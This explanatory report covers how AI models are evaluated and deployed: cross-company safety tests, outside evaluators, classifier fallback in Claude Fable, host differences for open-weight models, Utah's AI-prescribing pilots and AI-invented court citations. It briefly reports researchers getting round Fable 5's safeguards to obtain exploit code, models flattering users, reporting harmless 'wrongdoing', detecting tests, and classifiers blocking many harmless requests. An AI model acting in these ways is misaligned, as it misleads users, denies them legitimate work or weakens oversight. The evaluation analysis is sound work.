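Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help simulated users do harm. Every model tested except o3, including Anthropic's own, showed some sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The favourable findings about o3 are more believable than if OpenAI had reported them itself, because a company has little reason to praise a competitor.

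Each company in the exchange knew its own models better and had written its tests with them in mind, so an unfamiliar model might have done badly because of the test setup. The models were also already public, so the results could not influence the decision to release them.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Both companies have since given outside organisations much closer access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

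In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. Even a few weeks' delay could mean that many customers choose a model before they can read the assessment.

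Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them.

METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, published on 20 October, shows what outsiders can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because it trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. That reason will stop applying as the models improve, while good evidence about their aims might remain useful for longer.

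METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism is serious because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose a method gives a "low risk" result for 95% of safe models and 80% of dangerous ones. Someone who was 80% sure that a model was safe should be only 83% sure after seeing that result.

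METR also saw examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even if Anthropic had sound reasons for every redaction, the public version would have given readers too favorable an impression.

### Cheap tests and safety grades

Outsiders without special access can still run the same tests on many companies' models. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for doing this, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an employee's AI assistant discovering fraud. One model then plays the user and simulates the assistant's tools, the model being tested responds, and a third model reads the conversation and scores the behaviour. This takes little human work, so a small team can cover many situations.

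In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 such descriptions to test 14 models from several companies. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for risky behaviour, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Some models tried to report wrongdoing even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as a company putting sugar in sweets. A less careful test might have counted this as good behaviour.

Testing models in simulated situations and scoring them with judge models is inexpensive but sacrifices some accuracy. The situations may be unrealistic enough for the tested model to detect. Goel and colleagues also found that judge models give higher marks to models similar to themselves, so a narrow lead for a model similar to the judge is weak evidence that it is better. Repeating the scoring with judges from several companies would help show whether the lead is real.

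The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Zhipu, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems far more capable than today's.

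Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition did not cover all of the company's safety work. Reviewers can judge only what they can see, so a company that keeps good work private may get a low grade, and one that publishes impressive policies may get a higher grade than its conduct deserves. Readers may also disagree with the institute about which risks should count most.

More fundamentally, these grades rate companies, not models. A single grade for OpenAI would have covered both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, which it produced within weeks of each other under much the same policies, even though it considered only one of them fit for release.

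### Better tests or better models

A company that tests thoroughly can look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose two companies have models that each exceed their instructions once in every 1,000 tasks, on average. The first company runs 100 tests and has a 90% chance of seeing no violations. The second runs 5,000 and is almost certain to see at least one. If both publish their results honestly, the second company's model will probably look less safe, even though the two are equally reliable.

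For this reason, system cards from different companies seldom show which model behaves better. Differences are more likely to be real when someone runs the same tests with the same setup on every model, as Sehwag and colleagues did when they gave agents a choice between a permitted tool and a harmful one. Even then, the result holds only for the situations tested, and a model that recognises the test may escape detection.

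Testing can also create differences between the models that customers receive, because a developer that finds a fault can correct it or withhold the model. Tests of ability alone would have favoured releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wrote better and finished more tasks by itself than its predecessors.

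## How safeguards and hosting change the same model

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from all its customers. A developer can also release a model to everyone but limit what most users may do with it, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are one model under two sets of safeguards. With open-weight models, the differences come from the hosting companies, which may offer the same weights under the same name but return answers of different quality.

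### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all paying users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The only difference Mowshowitz notes between them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) is that Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

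A developer can offer more than two versions of the same model. When Anthropic launched the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June, it gave Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* also announced a plan to give selected biologists the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A security engineer, a biologist and an ordinary subscriber could therefore ask the same model the same question and get three different responses.

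### How a request reaches a weaker model

Smaller AI systems called classifiers check every request to Fable. They look for offensive hacking, much of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, and a few tasks in building large language models, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so an attached document can trigger a block even if the user's question is harmless.

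When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app reruns it on a less capable model, a process Anthropic calls fallback. Hacking requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, and the others go to Claude Opus 5. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. However, no model answers requests that try to extract Fable's reasoning, which would be valuable for distillation.

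Developers who connect their software to Fable through the API have to set up fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, and a separate field gives the reason the model stopped. A program that checks only the status code could record a refusal as a completed job.

### What fallback does to a score

How much the safeguards lower a test score depends on how the tester treats flagged tasks. Let f be the share of tasks that the classifiers flag, m the unrestricted model's score on those tasks, and w the weaker model's score on them. If the weaker model's answers count, the overall score falls by f(m − w). If every refusal counts as a failure, it falls by f × m. With f at 8%, m at 75% and w at 60%, the loss is 1.2 points when the weaker model's answers count and 6 points when refusals count as failures.

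Independent testers ran into this problem with Fable 5 in June. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing firm, published scores with and without fallback answers. The firm's overall index barely changed, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA Diamond, which has many chemistry and biology questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback, the second-best result of any model. Without fallback it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The entire difference of nearly 38 points comes from questions that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, answered correctly and that were counted in Fable 5's score.

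Artificial Analysis counted fallback answers too, and found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back to Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at the coding test Terminal-Bench switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, shows why the two models can be hard to separate afterwards. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. These were different tasks, so the second group may have been harder. Claude Code, the software used for the test, also recorded each switch in a log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

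The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want Anthropic to store its private questions. At launch, Anthropic kept all Fable traffic for 30 days to check for misuse. That retention is now only the default, and eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 without it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The score that includes fallback is usually more useful to a buyer, because it describes the product on sale. Someone assessing how dangerous the model could be needs the score for Mythos. In Anthropic's published results, most figures in the Fable 5.2 column are for Fable with its safeguards on, but the two cybersecurity scores and the protein-design score are for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels them, but a hurried reader could still credit Fable with 76.3% on a test of hacking, which its safeguards are meant to prevent. In June, Anthropic reported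 that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on such tests.

Only one test in the November results, a set of scientific research tasks, has scores for both versions. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. If the weaker model does 20 points worse on flagged tasks, the 0.7-point gap means the classifiers flagged about 3.5% of all the tasks. A gap this small could also be due to chance.

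### Harmless requests that the classifiers block

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests it believes are probably harmless, because a wider filter misses fewer dangerous ones. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Most blocked requests will be harmless even if the classifier is very accurate. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones.

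The safeguards mainly affect people in a few professions. Anthropic said at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback, but in Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 refused nearly all the questions on biology and cybersecurity. A toxicologist would be paying for a model that seldom answered, even though an accountant using the same model might never see a fallback notice.

Anthropic has since loosened the limits. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 then allowed some searches for weaknesses in source code, according to Anthropic. The company still advises against using any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development.

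A mistaken block can also cost the customer money. The customer pays for a request about biology, distillation or building language models even if a classifier stops it before Fable has written anything. The customer then pays separately for the answer from Opus, less a small credit. Anthropic says charging for blocked requests in these categories disrupts organised attacks on its safeguards, and that false alarms are rarest there.

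### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could do the same, and that even its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration code. The company had an interest in playing down the report, but it named eight such models, including two from OpenAI and one from Moonshot, so others can check the claim.

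Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Some American organisations had already received permission to use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. It blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A programmer who tried Fable 5 on 10 June and again on 2 July would have found it more likely to refuse, although Anthropic announced no change to the model itself.

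Changes to safeguards may reach different hosts at different times. Anthropic introduced the looser biology classifier on its own services on 6 August, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Until then, a biologist's chance of getting an answer from Fable 5 depended on which host the laboratory used.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from a company that has downloaded it. The developer also can't control how others run the model, and each host makes technical choices that change its output.

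Hosts can choose the numerical precision of a model's weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and a host can save memory and money by rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values within a block of weights. If those values run from −0.15 to 0.15 in steps of 0.02, a weight of 0.064 becomes 0.07. These small errors rarely matter when one next token is much more likely than the others. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding can reverse their order, and the model then continues the answer from a different token.

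Careful rounding only slightly lowers average scores. Kurtic and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran over 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models and found practically no loss with one 8-bit format and a loss of 1% to 3% with another. But *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), by Dutta and colleagues, showed that a compressed model can keep nearly the same score while many of its answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. So a user who knows which questions the original model gets wrong can't assume that the compressed one will fail on the same questions.

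Sometimes the model's developer, rather than the host, chooses low precision. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in a 4-bit format, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to run at 4 bits.

The prompt template can also cause trouble. It turns a conversation into one long text, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If a host uses different markers from those in training, the model may treat the user's words as the company's instructions, or keep writing after its answer should have ended. The template also determines whether the model's earlier reasoning stays in the text while the model works with tools. In 2025 MiniMax reported that its M2 model scored 87 on a set of simulated customer-service tasks when this reasoning was kept and 64 when it was removed.

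Hosts also set context limits, which cap how much text a model can take in at once. If a conversation is too long, some hosts reject it, so the user knows something is wrong. Others may drop part of it. Suppose a shop's first instruction to its assistant is never to refund more than $50. If the host drops the oldest text to make room, the assistant may later approve a $500 refund.

Tool use can fail even when the model makes no mistake. To use a tool, a model writes a short piece of structured text, such as the name of a booking service and a date. The host's software has to recognise this text and pass it to the tool. If the software is built for a slightly different format, the request appears in the chat as ordinary text and the booking isn't made.

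### How much hosts differ

Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, using problems from a mathematics competition. Most hosts scored 93.3%, while Amazon scored 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80%. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored customers' requests for high reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft fixed the fault within days. CompactifAI, a service that sells compressed models, scored lowest at 36.7%.

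Azure differed from most hosts by 13 points, more than many of the gaps between rival companies' models in the 2026 rankings. The difference came from one ignored setting, which a customer would have had trouble noticing in ordinary conversation.

Moonshot built a tool for finding such faults after users complained about other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model. Its K2 Vendor Verifier, published in September 2025, sends the same few thousand requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. It then compares when the model decides to use a tool. Later versions summarise the agreement as

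F1 = 2B / (2B + H + M)

where B is the number of requests on which both services call a tool, H the number on which only the host does, and M the number on which only Moonshot does. If both call a tool on 350 requests, only the host on 50 and only Moonshot on 150, F1 is 700 / 900, or 78%. A perfect score isn't realistic, since the model's choices vary somewhat even on Moonshot's own service.

The verifier also counts how many tool calls have the required form. In the first results, Moonshot's service called tools on about a quarter of 2,000 requests and made no formatting errors. A few hosts called tools less than half as often, and several others produced dozens of malformed calls. An agent might describe a search instead of running it if its host makes too few calls, or try to book a flight without giving a date if its host produces malformed ones.

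Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it gains if they look bad. However, it published the test so that they could run it themselves, and a host that finds a fault can fix it. In 2026 Moonshot expanded the project into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which also checks whether a host applies the right settings, handles images properly and stays accurate over very long answers. Long answers matter because rounding errors and memory faults may not show up in short ones.

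### Testing whether an endpoint serves the named model

A customer who suspects a host of running a different model can test for it statistically. Comparing single answers won't work, because the same model can give different answers even with random sampling turned off. In 2025, Thinking Machines sent one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times with sampling off and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The server had grouped the question with varying numbers of other requests, which changed the order in which it added numbers and therefore how it rounded them. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

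Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. They collected several replies to each prompt from an endpoint, which is a particular hosted service through which people reach a model, and several from a trusted copy of the weights. They scored how similar the replies were by counting the positions at which the texts matched, and calculated

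D = (similarity within endpoint) + (similarity within trusted copy) − 2 × (similarity between them)

If both sources run the same model, replies from different sources should be about as similar as replies from the same source, and D should be near zero. If the similarity is 0.6 within each source but only 0.5 between them, D is 0.2. To check whether this difference could be due to chance, a tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sources and counts how often D is at least as large.

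With about ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models because their replies differed significantly from those of Meta's original weights. A 5% false-alarm rate would account for only one or two of these. The differences aren't necessarily faults, since a host may have added its own instruction or changed a setting for good reason.

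A dishonest host could still evade such tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only tests have trouble detecting when a host compresses the model slightly or replaces it for only some requests. If a host replaces the model on one request in ten, about nine tenths of the tester's sample still comes from the genuine model.

Tests can be much more sensitive when an endpoint returns the probability of each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), by Chauvin and colleagues, describes a test that could detect a single step of further training by repeatedly requesting one token, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Many closed services don't provide these probabilities, partly because they are also useful for distillation.

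### Faults in Anthropic's own service

A closed model's developer can serve it badly too. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. One sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. Another occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. In the third, parts of the system worked at different numerical precisions and produced different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes the best token was dropped.

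The first fault began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change at the end of the month increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. On Amazon's cloud the share never exceeded 0.18%. Some customers were affected much more than others because the system tended to send users back to the same faulty server.

Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small samples could also have missed it. Initially, 0.8% of requests reached a faulty server, so someone who sent 100 requests, each routed at random, would have had a 45% chance of never reaching one. Complaints were hard to interpret because one user could see a sharp decline while another saw none, depending on which servers handled their requests.

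### What a user can check

A test result applies to a specific endpoint on a specific date. Claude Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, but a weaker model supplied over a third of that score, and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers. A usable record includes the host, the exact model version, the effort setting, the date and what happened to refused tasks.

The record should also state whether the tester used the developer's website or the API. A website can add instructions, a web search or a link to an official source before the user sees an answer, and a program that uses the API may get none of these. To compare the two, a tester has to ask both the same questions on the same day.

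When a model can fall back to another, customers can record which model wrote each answer and why each response ended. They should include requests from their own field in any trial, because an average refusal rate of 5% is a poor guide to how often a hospital laboratory's requests will be refused. If their legitimate work is often blocked, they can apply for verified access before signing a contract.

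The first thing to find out about an open-weight model is who is running it. Routing services such as OpenRouter can send successive requests to different hosts unless the customer specifies one. Hosts often state their precision and context limit. A customer can test the limit by putting an invented code word at the start of a very long document and asking for it at the end. The easiest way to check tool use is to send the same requests to the host and to the developer's own service, then compare the tool calls.

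Customers can also keep a set of their own tasks with known answers and rerun it every week or after any announced change. A customer who uses fresh tasks each time needs about 200 per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%. Repeating the same tasks usually requires fewer, since the customer can see which answers have changed.

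## How the cost of failure sets the terms of use

How much checking a model needs depends on how serious its mistakes are and who bears the consequences. In Utah, an AI system may now prescribe acne treatments, but only low-risk ones, and doctors check its work. Chatbots entered legal practice without any such trial, and judges now penalise people for citing court cases that a chatbot invented.

### The acne pilot in Utah

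On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company says no US state regulator had previously authorised AI to issue first-time prescriptions (ABC News, *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, 2026). Patients must be at least 18, and prices start at $4.99 a month. They prove their identity, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription 10 to 15 minutes later.

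The system can prescribe only topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It can't prescribe hormones or any other oral drug, including isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects. Fixed rules block the system or send the case to a doctor if the patient is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has organ impairment or another known reason to avoid the drug.

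These limits reduce the harm any one mistake can do. Doctors' reviews, which become lighter in three stages, give the state evidence of how often the system makes mistakes.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first 100 | two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | up to 500 | a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
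| 3 | all later patients | a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | none given |

The system can advance only if it agrees with the physicians in at least 95% of cases, misses no hard stops and causes no serious adverse events, and if the state approves in writing. If a patient has a severe reaction, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. It is unclear whether the second stage ends at 500 patients in total. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, described it as covering roughly the next 500, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

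The third stage can't begin before 28 December 2026, so the pilot is too young to have established much. There is a little more evidence from an older Utah pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But clinicians were still authorising every request, so this record reflects their work as well as the AI's. The state also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to the state with concerns about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) addressed them the next day.

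### What a run of good results can show

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper limit on the failure rate by asking which p would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is 3% after 100 patients without a serious adverse event and 0.6% after 500.

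That may be enough for an acne cream, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill. Showing that a fatal mistake happens less than once in 10,000 prescriptions would take about 30,000 patients without one. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a group of 500 patients would have a 95% chance of including no fatal mistakes. The state therefore can't rely on the pilot to rule out rare, severe harms, and has to prevent them by keeping dangerous drugs off the list.

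The 95% agreement requirement is a different kind of test because it allows some disagreements. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the system meets the requirement, but its long-run rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. A system that agrees with physicians only 92% of the time in the long run would still have about an 18% chance of passing on 100 cases.

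Utah set a harder test for Legion Health, whose AI system renews psychiatric prescriptions. The system must agree with clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and then in at least 99% of the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. A system with a true agreement rate of 95% would pass the acne test on 100 cases 62% of the time, but would pass Legion's first test less than 1% of the time.

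The consequences of failure may explain part of this difference. The Utah office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. But renewing a prescription is also an easier decision than writing a new one, so clinicians and the AI should agree more often on renewals.

### What the failure limit leaves out

The 3/n rule treats all patients alike. Suppose 20 of the first 500 have very dark skin, and the system is worse at reading photographs of them. Twenty good results put the limit for that group at about 14%, compared with 0.6% overall.

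Utah corrected a similar weakness in the Doctronic pilot. The system could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, even if very few were for some kinds of drug. Now each group of medications needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over five groups, the limit for each group would have been about 6% instead of 1.2%.

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if physicians miss some failures. If they notice a share c of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n patients rises from 3/n to 3/(cn). For physicians who notice 60% of failures, it rises from 3% to 5% after 100 patients and from 0.6% to 1% after 500. A second physician helps if the two make different mistakes. If each independently misses 40% of failures, both miss only 16%. But both may overlook a rash that doesn't show up in the photographs.

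In the third stage, physicians will see far fewer of the system's decisions. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in each month is wrong. Over a year, the 10% sample has a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 errors, but on average it will miss about 11 of them. Some patients will report problems at their weekly check-ins, and a physician must then review any side effect. But a patient who gets a harmless, useless cream may give up instead of reporting it.

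The limit also applies only to the patients and the system in the trial. Fadul told KSL that Nolla hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and 500 good results in adults would provide little evidence about teenagers. Updating the system could also mean that its earlier results no longer apply to the product in use.

Fadul also said that Nolla had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, but he didn't say how many failed. If none did, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.03%. Even then, a test on prepared cases can't show how real patients respond to treatment.

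### Invented citations in court

Lawyers began using chatbots before any regulator had tested them on court filings. Judges and opposing lawyers discover errors after a document is filed, and the person who filed it bears the consequences.

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Lawyers for a client suing an airline had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When the court questioned them, they submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion.

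Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

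The worldwide total is still growing, but new cases seem to be less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth with more than five weeks left. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. Reporting delays may explain part of it, because cases can take months to reach the database. The database grew by 1,644 cases between mid-December 2025 and late November 2026, but 1,390 of the cases date from 2026, so at least 254 of the additions were older.

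However, use of AI has been growing, so the rate of errors per filing may have fallen faster than the count. In a summer 2026 survey, 96% of law students working at firms said they used AI there, up from 80% a year earlier (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Nobody knows the actual rate, because nobody counts the filings that contain AI's work but in which no one has noticed an error.

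The most detailed breakdown comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. In October 2026 it counted 1,492 American cases in Charlotin's database. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 and lawyers for 587. Many people without a lawyer can't afford one, and they may have no good way to tell a real case from an invented one.

The penalties for lawyers are usually modest. Of the 587 cases, 116 led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment, with a median of $3,000. The largest payment was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Some of these payments include the other side's legal fees. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and also suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a Massachusetts judge barred a California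 lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

Clients can also suffer from mistakes their lawyers should have caught. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. It referred the lawyer for possible discipline and removed the citations, along with the client's arguments that depended on them, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026).

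The Nebraska case is also a reason to be cautious about incident counts. The lawyer said no generative AI had written that part of the brief, and the court didn't decide where the false citations came from. AI may well have been the cause, but the court record doesn't prove it. The firm Axis Intelligence still listed the case among the 48 documented incidents in its tracker of AI failures.

Such counts are even less useful for comparing models. Charlotin's database doesn't name the tool in 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers. ChatGPT appears most often in the rest, but it may simply have more users than its competitors. Products made for lawyers also appear. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that found invented or wrong material in 17% to 33% of such products' answers. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel,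 an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, the owner of the legal research service Westlaw. The court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted providers.

### How contracts, courts and insurers divide the cost

The loss from a wrong answer can fall on the model's developer, the company that builds a service on the model, or the user. Developers' contracts usually shift it towards the user. In its 2025 consumer terms, for example, OpenAI told users not to treat answers as their only source of truth and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid over the previous year.

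Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company's terms of service from excluding or limiting its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" caused by its AI. Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician, who is legally its prescriber. Nolla must also buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI, or set aside its own money for claims. The state gives up some enforcement of its licensing rules, but patients keep their right to sue.

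The arrangement has gaps. It doesn't stop Nolla from limiting its liability for purely financial losses, such as a subscription wasted on the wrong cream. Setting aside money protects patients only if the company has enough of it. In the later stages, prescriptions will go out under the physician's name before the physician has seen them. An analysis in *JAMA Health Forum* also found unresolved questions about accountability in the Doctronic pilot, according to TechRepublic.

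The agreement also doesn't bind any developer whose model Nolla might use. If a fault in such a model harmed a patient, the patient could sue Nolla, but Nolla might be able to recover only what its contract with the developer allowed.

Courts have tended to blame whoever presented the wrong answer as reliable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had offered the chatbot as a source of information about its fares, without warning users about errors, but argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a court in Georgia dismissed a claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The court noted that ChatGPT warned users about errors, and that the journalist who received the false statement soon found out it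 was untrue.

The European Union is shifting more of the cost of failure to developers. A 2024 directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for injury, damaged property or lost data caused by a defect, even if it wasn't negligent, and can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a client who lost money because of an invented citation.

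Some insurers have tried to avoid these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If an insurer adds the broadest one to a company's general liability policy, the policy doesn't cover injuries, property damage or defamation caused by generative AI. A company could therefore learn only after an accident that its policy doesn't cover its chatbot's mistakes.

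In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A policy might pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but the buyer would still bear any losses from the 5% of answers that were wrong from the start.

Insurers have particular reason to worry about models because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and a single fault triggers every claim, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. If different developers' models also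 share errors, as Kim and colleagues suspected, insuring customers of several developers would spread the risk less than it appears to.

### Whether paying for failures makes a supplier more reliable

A supplier that pays for its product's failures has a reason to prevent them. Critics of strict liability reply that the supplier may stop serving risky customers instead. Its choice depends on how much it earns from those customers.

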